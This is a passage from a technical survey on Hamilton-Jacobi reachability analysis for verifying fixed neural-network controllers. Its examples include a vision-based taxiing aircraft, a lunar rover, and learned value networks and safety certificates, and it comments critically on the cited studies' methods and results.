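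Tabbara and colleagues tested five systems, including the van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-dimensional system that, like a closed loop with a fixed policy, has no control input. They classified 97.7 percent of its state space in about five minutes. For a car-like vehicle with three state variables and three steering actions, they certified 973,616 of 1.7 million cells as safe, then simulated 1,000 steps from a random point in each certified cell. Every run kept at least the guaranteed margin. For a vehicle with five state variables, the program used up its 18 GB of memory during the ninth round of refinement, with only 11.5 percent of the space classified.

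The guarantee applies to the sampled system, so the state could enter the failure set and leave again between two samples. A small correction accounts for this. Every moment is within half a time step of a sample, so the margin between samples can be lower than the sampled margin by at most half a time step multiplied by the fastest rate at which l can fall. For the aircraft, with a time step of 0.1 seconds and a sideways speed of up to 2.35 m/s, the correction is 0.12 m. The analyst also has to bound the numerical error in Φ itself, and Tabbara and colleagues point to validated solvers for ordinary differential equations as a way to do this.

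## Bounding the Hamiltonian when errors pass through the network

The tube that Chakraborty and Bansal computed from morning images does not hold in the evening, because the image network makes different errors in different light. Instead of using images, Lin and colleagues assume that the estimate reaching the policy differs from the true state by at most a known amount, and let this perceptual error take its worst value at every moment. One computation then covers every time of day at which that limit holds. However, the error acts through the network, so the sign rule that finds the worst wind does not generally find the worst error.

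### Why the worst error can lie inside its range

The worst crosswind lies at one end of its range because ∇V · F is linear in the wind. A perceptual error e changes the control from π(x) to π(x + e), so without a disturbance the Hamiltonian is

H = min over e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e)).

The expression to minimize depends on e through the network's output and can have several local minima, so the minimization is non-convex. The global minimum may lie anywhere in the range of e, and a descent method can stop at a different local minimum.

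Suppose the policy in the one-state example includes the bump between 0.63 and 0.67. With an error e in the policy's input, the system is ẋ = x + π(x + e). If the true state is 0.7 and the error is at most 0.1, the policy's input lies between 0.6 and 0.8. At both ends of this range the control is −0.8 and the velocity is −0.1, towards the origin. But an error of −0.05 puts the input on the peak of the bump, where the control is −0.5 and the velocity is +0.2, away from the origin. An analyst who checked only the two ends would wrongly conclude that the state must move inward. Trying many errors takes a lot of computation and still proves nothing, because a narrow enough bump could fall between the trial values. With three error components and 100 values for each, a grid of a million nodes would need 10¹² network evaluations.

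Perceptual errors also do harm in a different pattern from disturbances. Take the same example without the bump. A disturbance of 0.1 moved the tipping point from 0.8 to 0.7. A perceptual error of up to 0.1 leaves it at 0.8, because the network pushes inward at its full strength for every input above 0.5. The error can only hold the state away from the origin. If ē is the largest allowed error, the worst velocity in the middle region is

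x − 1.6(x − ē) = −0.6x + 1.6ē,

which is zero at x = 2.67ē. For ē = 0.1 the state can come to rest at 0.27, well short of the tipping point. At ē = 0.3 the resting point reaches 0.8 and merges with the tipping point. Any larger error limit removes both, and given enough time the error can then drive the state into the failure set from anywhere. With ē = 0.35, a constant error takes the state from the origin to failure in about seven seconds. A small increase in the error limit can thus turn a large safe region into none.

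### Folding the sensor and the estimator into the loop

Lin and colleagues call their method RoVer-CoRe, for robust verification of controllers via Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. A sensor map p turns the state into an observation, such as an image. An estimator q turns the observation and an error e into a state estimate, and the policy turns the estimate into a control. Substituting each step into the next gives a single closed loop,

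h(x, d, e) = f(x, π(q(p(x), e)), d),

whose only free inputs are the disturbance d and the error e. Both act against the controller, so the fixed-policy equation applies with

H = min over d and e of ∇V · h(x, d, e).

This step requires a fixed policy. A free controller would have to choose its control from the estimate alone, but the standard equation lets it use the true state. Lin and colleagues leave the harder problem of a free controller to future work.

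They then write the estimate as x + e. Any estimator fits this form if the limits on e are wide enough, but wider limits enlarge the tube. This form leaves out any dependence of the error on the state. In unchanging surroundings, TaxiNet makes the same error whenever the aircraft is in the same state, but the analysis allows any error within the limits and lets it change from one instant to the next.

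### Exact minimization for the taxiing aircraft

If the policy is simple, the minimization has an exact solution. The aircraft's steering formula is u = tan(a p̂_x + b θ̂), with a = −0.013 and b = −0.44 when distances are in metres and angles in radians. The tangent rises steadily over the relevant range, and its argument is linear in the two errors. The product β₃u is therefore smallest when each error is at one end of its range:

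e_p = −sign(β₃a) ē_p and e_θ = −sign(β₃b) ē_θ.

Lin and colleagues print "sin", presumably a misprint, where the minimization gives the sign function. For β₃ = 1, sin(β₃a) is −0.013, so implementing the formula as printed would apply only 1.3 percent of the permitted offset error and could make the tube far too small.

The limits are based on the image network's recorded errors on a test set of runway images from the X-Plane simulator. A coverage of 0.99 means that the limits contain 99 percent of the recorded errors. Solving the equation for each coverage over a horizon of 20 seconds gives a tube that grows as the coverage rises. An aircraft that starts on the centreline, 100 m along the runway and pointing straight ahead, stays outside the tube up to a coverage of 0.9968.

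A small-angle calculation shows how the errors move the aircraft. If both errors stay constant at their limits, the aircraft settles at the offset where the formula commands no turn, which is

ē_p + (b/a) ē_θ ≈ ē_p + 34 ē_θ.

A constant error of one metre in the estimated offset moves the aircraft by one metre, and a constant heading error of one degree moves it by about 0.6 m. The start becomes unsafe when these displacements add up to about 10 m. The aircraft comes very close to the full displacement within the 20 seconds without overshooting it, and in this approximation no varying error does more harm than a constant one. Allowing the error to change at every instant therefore adds almost no pessimism for this start.

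#### Choosing better gains

Lin and colleagues also use the value function to tune the controller. They fix the coverage at 0.997, slightly above the original controller's limit, and compute the value at the starting state for many pairs of gains a and b. The original pair is unsafe at this coverage, but a region of other pairs is safe. Since each solve takes at most 2 seconds, a sweep over 1,000 pairs would take about half an hour.

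One of the unsafe controllers has a large heading gain and drifts off the runway while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline. This happens because the ratio b/a multiplies the heading error. Another has a large gain on the offset and over-corrects. Changing a to −0.05, for example, cuts the ratio from 34 to 9, but the aircraft then swings past its resting point. An error that reverses in time with the swings can push it to about 1.5 times the resting offset, so it matters in this case that the error can vary over time. A good pair of gains has to balance the amplified heading error against the overshoot.

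### From single images to a whole run

Coverage describes individual images, but a safety guarantee has to hold for a whole run. If the network processes ten images per second, a 20-second run contains 200. If their errors were independent and each stayed within the limits with probability 0.9968, all 200 would do so with probability 0.9968²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53. The chance of at least one error outside the limits would then be about 47 percent, and the guarantee no longer applies once such an error occurs.

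An error outside the limits does not necessarily cause a failure. An outlier that lasts a tenth of a second changes the heading by perhaps two degrees, and the network can correct this using later images. But successive images look alike, so their errors are not independent. A run is therefore less likely to contain any outliers, but those that occur last longer. The painted side marking caused errors for long enough to steer the aircraft off the runway. The figure of 0.9968 is also an average over the test set, so the share of large errors may be much higher in one part of the runway.

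For a 95 percent chance that 200 independent errors all stay within the limits, the coverage would have to be 0.99974. At that rate, about one image in 3,900 would be an outlier, so estimating the coverage would take a large test set. A more direct approach is to test whole runs and record the largest error in each. The limits could also vary with the state, which would add little computation because the solver minimizes the Hamiltonian separately at every node. Wider limits near the side marking and narrower ones elsewhere would describe the network better than one pair of numbers for the whole runway.

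#### Estimates with a memory

Many robots use an estimator that combines each new measurement with a prediction from the previous estimate. In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) add to the state this estimate and its covariance, a matrix that describes the likely size and direction of the error. The adversary then chooses the innovation, the difference between the actual and predicted measurements, within a fixed number of standard deviations. They also enlarge the failure set in proportion to the current uncertainty.

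Paudel and Borquez leave the control free, but their construction would also suit a fixed policy. The estimate would be one of the grid's coordinates, so the network's output would be known at every node. The innovation enters the estimator's equation linearly, so the sign rule would apply again. The drawback is the number of dimensions, since a car with three state variables becomes a nine-dimensional problem.

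Paudel and Borquez's guarantee also applies only to single moments, and they state that they do not establish one for the whole trajectory. With error limits of three standard deviations, a positive value means that the true position is outside the failure set with a probability of at least 0.989 at that instant, provided that the errors are Gaussian and the filter's covariance estimate is correct. In simulation, a small quadrotor with these limits had no collisions in 2,000 runs past an obstacle, and with limits of two standard deviations it collided in 1.55 percent of runs. These results suggest that the method is more cautious than its theorem requires, at least for the noise in the simulation.

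### Bounding the output of a network

For most networks the exact minimum over e is out of reach. Lin and colleagues then use limits on the network's output. Let U(x) be a box that contains π(x + e) for every allowed error. The solver minimizes over this box instead of over the errors:

H(x, ∇V) ≥ min over d, and over u in U(x), of ∇V · f(x, u, d).

If the control enters the dynamics linearly, u behaves like an ordinary disturbance and the sign rule gives the minimum. The construction is similar to the one for policies whose output jumps, but it uses the error limits instead of the small radius r.

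The box comes from a network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed output bounds for all inputs in a region. In the one-state example without the bump, let the true state be 0.55 and the error at most 0.1, so the network's input z lies between 0.45 and 0.65. The first hidden unit is active throughout this range. The second receives 2z − 1, which ranges from −0.1 to 0.3, so it may be active or inactive.

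Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, bounds each unit separately. The first unit's output lies between 1.9 and 2.3 and the second's between 0 and 0.3, which puts the control between −1.04 and −0.48. The true range is −0.80 to −0.72. The bounds on the control are loose because they combine outputs that the two units never produce for the same input.

The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Lin and colleagues use, tracks how both units depend on z. It encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines, so that the network's output lies between two linear functions of the input. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the range. In the example, it limits the control to at most −0.4z − 0.54, whose largest value is −0.72, the true maximum. The lower line passes through zero with any slope α from 0 to 1. A slope of 0 gives a lower bound of −1.04 and a slope of 1 gives −0.80, the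 true minimum, so the program searches for slopes that tighten the bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, it can treat the cases "unit on" and "unit off" separately, using multipliers β to include these conditions in the calculation.

A loose bound on the control can change the result. The value falls as the state moves outward, so the worst control at 0.55 is the largest one. The true maximum gives a velocity of 0.55 − 0.72 = −0.17, towards the origin. Interval arithmetic gives 0.55 − 0.48 = +0.07, which falsely suggests that the state can move outward.

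The shape of the box matters only if the policy has several outputs. A continuous network with one output produces every value between its minimum and maximum, so an interval has the right shape and any excess width comes from the verifier. If a network sets both speed and turn rate and always reduces speed for sharp turns, the box would include full speed combined with the sharpest turn, which the network never outputs. Lin and colleagues suggest using a convex hull in such cases, or spending more computing time on tighter bounds.

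### The comparison principle

By the comparison principle, a smaller Hamiltonian gives a smaller value, as the one-step argument indicated. Suppose that H₁(x, p) ≤ H₂(x, p) for every state x and every possible gradient p. Let V₁ and V₂ be continuous viscosity solutions of the variational inequality with these Hamiltonians and the same failure function l. Then V₁ ≤ V₂ everywhere. Every state with V₂ ≤ 0 also has V₁ ≤ 0, so the tube from H₁ contains the tube from H₂.

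Liu, Cho and Choi (2026), in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian Under Parametric Uncertainty*, give a short proof. Let a smooth function φ touch V₁ from above at some state and time before T. Since V₁ is a viscosity solution for H₁, at that point

min{ ∂φ/∂t + H₁(x, ∇φ), l − φ } ≥ 0.

Replacing H₁ with the larger H₂ can only raise the first entry, so the inequality still holds. V₁ therefore satisfies the "touching from above" condition for the H₂ equation, which makes it a subsolution. V₂ satisfies both this condition and the "touching from below" condition, so it is also a supersolution. By a standard theorem, a supersolution is nowhere below a subsolution with the same final values, so V₁ ≤ V₂.

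Most of the difficulty lies in that theorem, whose usual versions require the Hamiltonian to vary regularly with the state. A verifier's bounds may not vary regularly, for instance if the program splits more cases at one state than at the next. For a fixed policy, a direct argument avoids this requirement. Along any trajectory of the real loop, under any disturbance and error signals, the policy's output always lies in U(x), so an adversary that chooses u freely from U(x) can produce the same trajectory. The adversary may also be able to produce other trajectories, so the lowest margin over all its trajectories cannot be higher than the lowest margin over the real ones.

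Choi and colleagues use a similar argument for a free control. They set up a fictitious game in which one player chooses a measured velocity and the other chooses the worst deviation from it, then show that the real system always corresponds to a less harmful choice by the second player.

Neither proof limits how much safety margin a loose bound can remove. In the one-state example, if the upper bound on the control is 0.1 too high everywhere, the tube grows as much as it would under an outward disturbance of 0.1.

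### Lower bounds from measured motion

The comparison principle applies wherever the lower bound comes from, including measurements of a system that no one has modelled. The data-driven Hamiltonian of Choi and colleagues uses velocities v_i measured at states x_i. For a fixed policy without a disturbance, each measurement gives a valid bound, so the largest one is the best:

H(x, p) ≥ max over i of [ p · v_i − L_F |x − x_i| |p| ].

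This form could suit a camera-based controller because it needs only L_F and the measured motion of the complete loop. Choi and colleagues tested their free-control version on a simulated XV-15, an aircraft whose rotors tilt between hover and forward flight. After 20 rounds of simulated test flights, the computed safe set contained 51.6 percent of the true set's volume, and no flight violated the safety limits. They estimated the required Lipschitz constants from flight data, so the result depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

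Liu and colleagues avoid using a Lipschitz constant by assuming more about the equations of motion. They assume the velocity is a combination of known functions with unknown coefficients, such as the ratio of thrust to mass. They use noisy measurements from a few short trajectories to compute a Gaussian distribution for the coefficients. The lower bound is the mean of p · f minus a multiple of its standard deviation, and it holds for all states and gradients at once with a chosen probability, 90 percent in their tests. With a free control, the solver has to maximize this expression over the control at every node. Under a fixed policy the control is known, so the bound would be an explicit formula.

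In a test with two state variables, using the mean without the standard deviation labelled some unsafe states as safe. In a second test, with a six-variable lunar lander, Liu and colleagues stored V in a neural network, and 19 of 1,000 simulated runs from its safe set left the permitted region. With a network trained on the exact Hamiltonian, 54 of 1,000 did. A correct Hamiltonian therefore does not make up for errors in V, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that learned value functions do not automatically inherit the guarantee.

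### A rover driving in the dark

Lin and colleagues base their second case study on Endurance, a NASA concept for a rover that would drive long distances during the lunar night. The rover estimates its motion by comparing successive camera images, and its error grows in the dark. Turning on the headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. After t′ seconds without light, the error is at most 0.1t′ metres in each position coordinate and 0.02t′ radians in heading. The rover drives at 1 m/s and must avoid several round obstacles.

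Lin and colleagues compare two controllers. The first is a planner whose commands they store on a grid, so the program can find all possible outputs by listing the entries within the error limits. The second is a network trained to imitate the planner, and α,β-CROWN bounds its outputs. Because the error limits change with time, α,β-CROWN must compute bounds at every combination of state and time, on a grid of 100⁴ points. Computing these bounds took about 30 minutes on a graphics card, and solving the equation afterwards took about 20 seconds. The verifier thus handled more than 50,000 boxes per second, which probably left little time for splitting cases.

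The network's tube was larger than the planner's at every horizon. Lin and colleagues attribute this to imperfect imitation and loose bounds, but the comparison does not separate the two causes. An engineer could estimate the looseness by running the network at many sampled errors around each node. The sampled outputs span at most the true range, so apart from numerical error, the true tube contains the tube computed from them and lies inside the verifier's.

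For the planner, the exact minimization finds unsafe states that the random simulations missed and identifies the errors that cause each failure. Output bounds do not identify these errors, because the solver finds the worst control in the box, and there may be no error that makes the network produce it. A state with V ≤ 0 may therefore be safe, and confirming a failure requires a separate search for harmful errors.

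#### When to turn on the headlights

Lin and colleagues use the same method to save energy. They first compute the tube for a rover that drives with its lights always on and so has no perceptual error. They then treat this tube as the failure set for driving in the dark. For each state, they compute the earliest time at which growing errors could bring the rover into the tube. The rover can leave its lights off until then, because it can still continue safely if it turns them on before entering the tube. It can look up this time when it switches the lights off, while it still knows its position exactly.

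In simulations from starting states that had led to collisions in the dark, both controllers avoided the obstacles and drove for long stretches without light. The lights came on slightly earlier under the network's schedule. The guarantee after the lights come on lasts only as long as the horizon of the error-free tube, so guaranteeing a longer drive requires either a longer horizon or a set in which the rover can remain safe indefinitely.

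### Covering the states between nodes

Lin and colleagues describe their result for the network as conservative but sound, meaning that every starting state outside the tube is guaranteed to be safe. The comparison principle supports this claim when the equation is solved exactly and the bounds are valid at every state. But a numerical solution is approximate and has bounds only at the grid nodes.

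A box around a node covers the inputs that the policy can receive when the true state is exactly at that node. If the true state lies half a cell to the right and the error also points right, the policy's input falls outside the box. For the one-state policy with the bump, nodes at 0.6 and 0.7 and errors of up to 0.02 give boxes from 0.58 to 0.62 and from 0.68 to 0.72. Neither box contains the bump, so the grid computation misses the fault even though the verifier's bounds are correct at each node.

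The remedy is to widen the input box by half a cell in every direction. The box around 0.6 then runs from 0.53 to 0.67 and includes the peak of the bump. On the rover's grid, half a cell is about 0.10 m along the course, 0.05 m across it and 0.03 radians in heading. This adds modestly to the error limits after five seconds in the dark, which are 0.5 m, 0.5 m and 0.1 radians. Just after the lights go off, when those limits are close to zero, the widening accounts for nearly the whole box. A strict lower bound must also allow for changes in the rest of the velocity within a cell. For the rover, half a cell of heading changes the sideways speed by up to 0.03 m/s.

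Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction*, estimate unknown dynamics with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and an uncertainty for the velocity at every state and control. They offer two safety factors for the uncertainty, one covering the whole continuous region and the other covering only the solver's grid points. In a test at the 90 percent level, the first recovered 63.0 percent of the true safe set and the second recovered 74.6 percent, so covering the states between grid points reduced the recovered share by 11.6 percentage points. The theorem for the second factor compares two numerical solutions on the same grid, so it does not cover the states between grid points or the error of the numerical method.

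That numerical error remains even if every bound covers a full cell. With a monotone scheme, lowering the Hamiltonian at the nodes can only lower the computed values, so the comparison principle has an exact counterpart on the grid. The scheme's error can still raise V, as it did when the first-order solver marked the start at 1.25 as safe. WENO5 has no such counterpart. The cell-by-cell method of Tabbara and colleagues could close both gaps in discrete time. A program could take the output bounds for a whole cell, widen them by the perceptual error, and use them to enclose every state that the rover might reach one step later. It would then take the lowest bound on V among the cells that this enclosure touches. The resulting tube would be sound for the sampled system, but larger, because each step would add over-approximation.

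## Learning the value function when a grid is too large

A grid with 100 nodes per axis has 10⁶ nodes for three state variables and 10¹² for six. Storing one number per node on the larger grid takes about four terabytes. Collecting the policy's outputs would take more than 700 years at 23 milliseconds per node, the rate of the aircraft computation. For larger systems, researchers therefore store V in a second neural network, the value network. Training adjusts this network and leaves the policy unchanged.

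### Training a network to satisfy the equation

The best-known method of this kind is DeepReach, by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin. Its value network V_θ takes a state and a time and returns a value, with θ standing for the weights. The units apply a sine instead of a ReLU, so V_θ is smooth and software can compute its derivatives exactly. At randomly drawn states and times, the training program evaluates the residual

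min{ ∂V_θ/∂t + H(x, ∇V_θ), l(x) − V_θ(x, t) },

which is zero everywhere for the exact solution, and adjusts the weights to reduce its average size. A second term in the loss penalizes any difference between V_θ(x, T) and l(x). Training begins at time T, where the answer is known, and gradually extends to earlier times. A later variant, which Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, use as their baseline, sets V_θ = l(x) + (T − t)·N(x, t), where N is the network's raw output. The final condition then holds exactly.

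A typical value network has three layers of 512 units, or about half a million weights. Going from three to six state variables adds only 1,536 weights, although a more complicated value function may need a larger network and more training.

Training is simpler for a fixed policy. In the standard problem, H contains the best control, which depends on ∇V_θ, so it changes as the network learns. Early in training, the gradient may point in the wrong direction, and the residual is then computed with the wrong control. With a fixed policy and no disturbance, H = ∇V_θ · F(x), and the program can compute F(x) once for each sampled state.

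When there is no disturbance, simulation can also supply training targets that are exact apart from integration error. The value at any state on a simulated run is the lowest margin from there to the end. A ten-second run with ten control updates per second computes 100 policy outputs and labels 100 states, so it takes no more computation per state than evaluating the residual. The value network can learn from these labels by ordinary regression. When the control is free, labeling a state requires finding good controls first. MADR, an extension of DeepReach that Givens and colleagues also test, obtains approximate labels from a planning algorithm and regenerates them during training. With a disturbance, a simulation gives only an upper bound on V, because another disturbance might lead to a lower margin.

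### From a small residual to a small error

For pure advection, a bound on the residual translates directly into a bound on the error. Suppose that

r(x, t) = ∂V_θ/∂t + F(x) · ∇V_θ

is at most ε in size everywhere, and that V_θ(x, T) differs from l(x) by at most ε_T. Follow the closed loop's trajectory ξ from the state x at time t. By the chain rule, V_θ changes along it at the rate r, so

V_θ(x, t) = V_θ(ξ(T), T) − ∫ r dτ, with τ running from t to T.

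The exact solution stays constant along the same trajectory, so V(x, t) = l(ξ(T)). Subtracting gives

|V_θ(x, t) − V(x, t)| ≤ ε_T + ε(T − t) ≤ ε_T + εT.

For example, if the aircraft's residual never exceeds 0.05 m/s over ten seconds and the final condition holds exactly, the computed margin is wrong by at most half a metre. The bound contains no Lipschitz constant, so a steep policy does not weaken the bound, although a small residual may be harder to achieve with such a policy.

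With the l − V entry included, the error is at most εT plus the larger of ε and ε_T. The upper bound on V_θ comes from stopping the integral at the moment of lowest margin, and the lower bound comes from stopping it at the first moment when V_θ is within ε of l.

The argument holds only if the residual is small at every state the trajectory visits, including any outside the training region. DeepReach minimizes an average over samples, which can be small even when the residual is large in a narrow region. The error a trajectory accumulates in such a region grows with the time it spends there, so it can be large if the trajectory stalls.

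*Convergence Guarantees for Neural Network-Based Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hofgard, 2024) therefore uses the largest residual as the loss instead of the average. Hofgard proves that if this loss goes to zero over a sequence of networks, their values converge uniformly to the true value on every bounded region. In a test with two aircraft that could collide, he started from a network trained on the average loss for about 16 hours. Five more minutes of training on the largest sampled residual noticeably reduced its maximum error.

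Hofgard assumes a classical solution, meaning one differentiable everywhere, but avoidance problems rarely have one. When the control is free, kinks are an obstacle for a smooth value network. For the equation |u′| − 1 = 0, any smooth curve over the tip of the tent has slope 0 somewhere, and the residual there has size 1 however closely the curve follows the tent. A fixed policy without a disturbance avoids this because its Hamiltonian is linear in the gradient. Rounding off a kink produces weighted averages of the gradients on its two sides. If those gradients satisfy the advection equation, their averages do too, apart from a small error due to the change in F across the rounded region. The trajectory argument doesn't require V to be smooth either.

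### Proving the bound or erring on the safe side

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec et al., 2025) proves a bound on the residual with dReal, a solver that searches for values satisfying a formula. Here, the formula is satisfied by any state and time at which the terminal error exceeds ε₁ or the residual exceeds ε₂. If dReal proves that no such point exists, V_θ is within ε₁ + ε₂(T − t) of the true value, the same bound as for advection. If it finds one, training resumes with a tenth of the samples near that point. dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, so a point it reports may be spurious, but its proof that none exists is valid.

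Their example is a double integrator, a point whose acceleration is the control, and the value network has 16 hidden units. The solver certified a total error of 0.30 in 1,367 seconds and found a counterexample to 0.27 in 22 seconds. After the network was trained further, the solver certified 0.27 and then 0.243, the latter in about an hour and a half. Further training could not reach the next target. An error of 0.243 is large here because the function describing the initial set has a minimum of only −0.5. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that dReal limits the size of the network in practice. A network with three layers of 512 units is far larger than the one in this example.

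Givens and colleagues aim for errors on the safe side. DeepReach penalizes positive and negative residuals equally, so V_θ is often above the true value and some unsafe states appear safe. Their method, ConDR, sets

V_θ = l(x) − (T − t)·softplus(N(x, t)),

where softplus is a smooth function that is always positive. V_θ therefore never exceeds l. The loss then pushes ∂V_θ/∂t + H above a small positive margin ε. For a fixed policy without a disturbance, it is easy to see why this helps. If r ≥ 0 everywhere, V_θ cannot fall along a trajectory, so its value now is at most its value at any later moment, which is at most l there. V_θ is thus no higher than the lowest margin, which is V. In the language of the comparison principle, V_θ is a subsolution. Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of their shifted problem lies between V − ε(T − t) and V.

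A value network that marked every state as unsafe would also satisfy the one-sided condition. In a test without the loss term that prevents this, training produced such a network.

On the two-aircraft problem, whose solution is known, V_θ was at or below the true value at 96 percent of states, compared with 66 percent for DeepReach. In a six-dimensional version of the problem, the figures were 99 and 47 percent. Givens and colleagues also used the value networks as safety filters for a quadrotor with 13 state variables. The quadrotor, started from initial states not verified as safe, collided in 5.2 percent of runs with ConDR, 8.1 percent with DeepReach and 8.5 percent without a filter. Some of these initial states may have been unsafe under any control.

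The trained network satisfies the inequality only approximately. If r never falls below −δ, the true tube lies inside the set where V_θ ≤ δT, but finding a valid δ requires checking the whole region. Givens and colleagues estimate δ from 200,000 samples. With 99.9 percent confidence, their estimate holds on 99 percent of the sampled region, but a trajectory could still spend time in the rest, where r may fall below −δ.

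Hofgard, Solanki and colleagues, and Givens and colleagues all study a control optimized against a disturbance. Their theorems also apply to a fixed policy, with F(x, d) as the dynamics, if F meets their regularity conditions. The margin in ConDR would also cover errors in a model of the closed loop if they change ∇V_θ · F by at most ε. CARe would need a formula for the policy as well as for the value network, which is available for a small ReLU policy but not for one that steers an aircraft from rendered camera images.

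### The taxiing aircraft under different skies

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) applies DeepReach to the frozen TaxiNet controller. Besides the state and time, the value network takes the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the cloud cover (clear or overcast) as inputs. Each of the five runways has its own network, because training became unstable when a single network had to cover all five. The horizon is ten seconds.

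At Grant County, the morning and evening tubes were similar, even though the aircraft casts a visible shadow on the runway in the evening. Clear and overcast skies also gave similar tubes. The controller averages and shrinks each image before the network receives it, which removes most of the difference in colour. The night tube differed from the morning one in the same way as in the earlier grid study.

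The computation took about 15 hours, including two for training, compared with an estimated 19 hours on a grid. The saving is small because images take up most of the time in both methods, and because time of day and cloud cover stay constant during a run, so six three-dimensional grids cover all the combinations. The advantage over a grid would be much larger for a system with six state variables that all change. Chakraborty and colleagues report that the neural tubes agree with the earlier grid results, but they give no bound on the value network's error.

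#### A detector trained on the tube

The neural tube labels an image as a failure if the aircraft would leave the runway starting from the state in which the image was taken. Chakraborty and colleagues trained an image classifier on 240,000 of these labeled images, taken at three runways in the morning and at night. They tested it on evening images, some of them from two runways not in the training set.

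These labels differ from those based on the size of TaxiNet's estimation error. Some states with large errors are safe because the aircraft recovers, while in other states small errors take it off the runway. Disagreement among five separately trained copies of TaxiNet was also a poor indicator of unsafe states, since all five sometimes gave wrong estimates with high confidence.

The classifier flags an image when its estimated probability of failure exceeds a threshold. Chakraborty and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, using the scores of failure images held out of training. They aimed for a recall of 99.5 percent, meaning that the classifier should flag 99.5 percent of failure images. Average recall on the evening images rose from 98.0 percent with an ordinary threshold to 99.2 percent, but additional false alarms lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 89.8 percent. At San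 Francisco, which was not in the training set, accuracy was only about 71 percent. Chakraborty and colleagues write that recall reached at least 99.5 percent on the training runways, but their table lists values as low as 98.3 percent.

The recall guarantee holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, and images from a new runway or time of day do not. Recalibrating with images from the test conditions brought the average to 99.5 percent. Even then, the guarantee covers only agreement with the neural tube's labels, not errors in the tube itself.

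#### Slowing down and retraining

In one experiment, the aircraft reduced its speed by 0.01 m/s each time the detector flagged an image. The tube shrank from 25.75 to 14.83 percent of the state space, a reduction of 42 percent. At 25 images per second, an aircraft that receives constant warnings covers 37.5 m in ten seconds instead of 50 m, so some failures may have been delayed past the horizon rather than prevented. A longer horizon would distinguish the two cases.

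Chakraborty and colleagues also retrained TaxiNet on failure images from Grant County, labelled with the aircraft's true position and heading. The tube's volume fell by 20 percent. On a runway in Atlanta, the average estimation error over 125 trajectories fell by 10 percent, but some previously safe starts became unsafe. Another runway merging from the right also caused failures, and none of the added images showed anything similar. Retraining produces a new policy, so the tube has to be recomputed.

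### Certificates for an unlimited horizon

A network V_θ can certify safety without closely approximating V. In discrete time, let Φ(x) be the next state under the frozen policy, and let C be the set where V_θ > 0. If every state in C has l > 0, and Φ(x) is in C whenever x is, then a run that starts in C stays safe forever, though C may leave out many safe states. Yang and colleagues verify these two conditions, using the opposite sign convention.

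To check the second condition, a solver searches for a state with V_θ(x) > 0 and V_θ(Φ(x)) ≤ 0. If V_θ, the dynamics and the policy are all piecewise linear, the search becomes a mixed-integer linear program, with one binary variable per ReLU unit to encode whether the unit is on or off. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the condition holds throughout the region.

Yang and colleagues first train V_θ on the discrete-time equation, then use a fast gradient search to find and remove most violations. They call the exact solver only when that search finds no more, and add each violation the solver finds to the training data. Repeated corrections tend to shrink C, sometimes until it is empty, so Yang and colleagues also train the network to add safe states from which the policy enters C in one step. They train neighbouring states to activate the same units, which reduces the number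 of linear pieces the solver must consider. Without such measures, checking a fairly small network for a four-dimensional system could take more than two hours. Their program, Cersyve, produced verified networks for all nine of their test systems, which have two to six state variables, but they note that success on other systems is not guaranteed.

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) change how the program looks for violations. It builds randomized decision trees that divide the state space into boxes, finds boxes where violations are common, and draws many training states from each. The exact solver still makes the final check. The value networks have two layers of 32 units. In the table, the certified share is the percentage of states in C among those from which a 100-step simulation stayed safe. The times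 cover the whole refinement process.

| System | State variables | Certified share, gradient search | Certified share, enumeration | Time, gradient search | Time, enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 4 min | 2 min |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 97 min | 21 min |
| Model racing car | 4 | none within limit | 61.6% | over 150 min | 29 min |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 139 min | 33 min |
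| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 133 min | 29 min |

The figures are averages over three random initializations. The certified region for the cart and pole was slightly smaller, although Clement and colleagues claim larger regions on all benchmarks. The gains for the pendulum and unicycle are within or close to the variation between runs, but the time savings are clearer. Both methods leave at least half of the safe states for the cart and pole uncertified, and even enumeration leaves about 30 percent uncertified for the robot arm.

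#### The model behind the certificate

The solver needs a piecewise-linear Φ, but most real dynamics are not piecewise linear. Clement and colleagues therefore train another ReLU network on sampled motion and verify the certificate for this model of the closed loop. The guarantee applies to the real system only if the model matches it on C. If the model's next state is wrong by at most η, a stricter check could cover the error by requiring V_θ at the predicted next state to exceed η times the Lipschitz constant of V_θ. This would also require a proof that η bounds the model's error.

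The certified policy for the model racing car steers towards the middle of the free corridor, and in the verified model, the corridor's width is constant. In a more realistic simulator with changing corridors, sensing errors and a steering delay, this policy alone collided in four of five runs. A filter that used it as a backup for a faster controller had no collisions in five runs. But the filter also braked when the predicted state left C, and the certificate does not cover braking, so the result is better evidence for the complete system than for the certificate.

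### The policy's value as a barrier function

The filter for the racing car lets another controller act as long as the next state stays in C, and otherwise applies the certified policy. A control barrier function serves the same purpose in continuous time. It is a function B that is positive only at safe states, and wherever B > 0, some control u must satisfy

∇B · f(x, u) ≥ −aB,

with a fixed positive constant a. B may fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never reaches zero.

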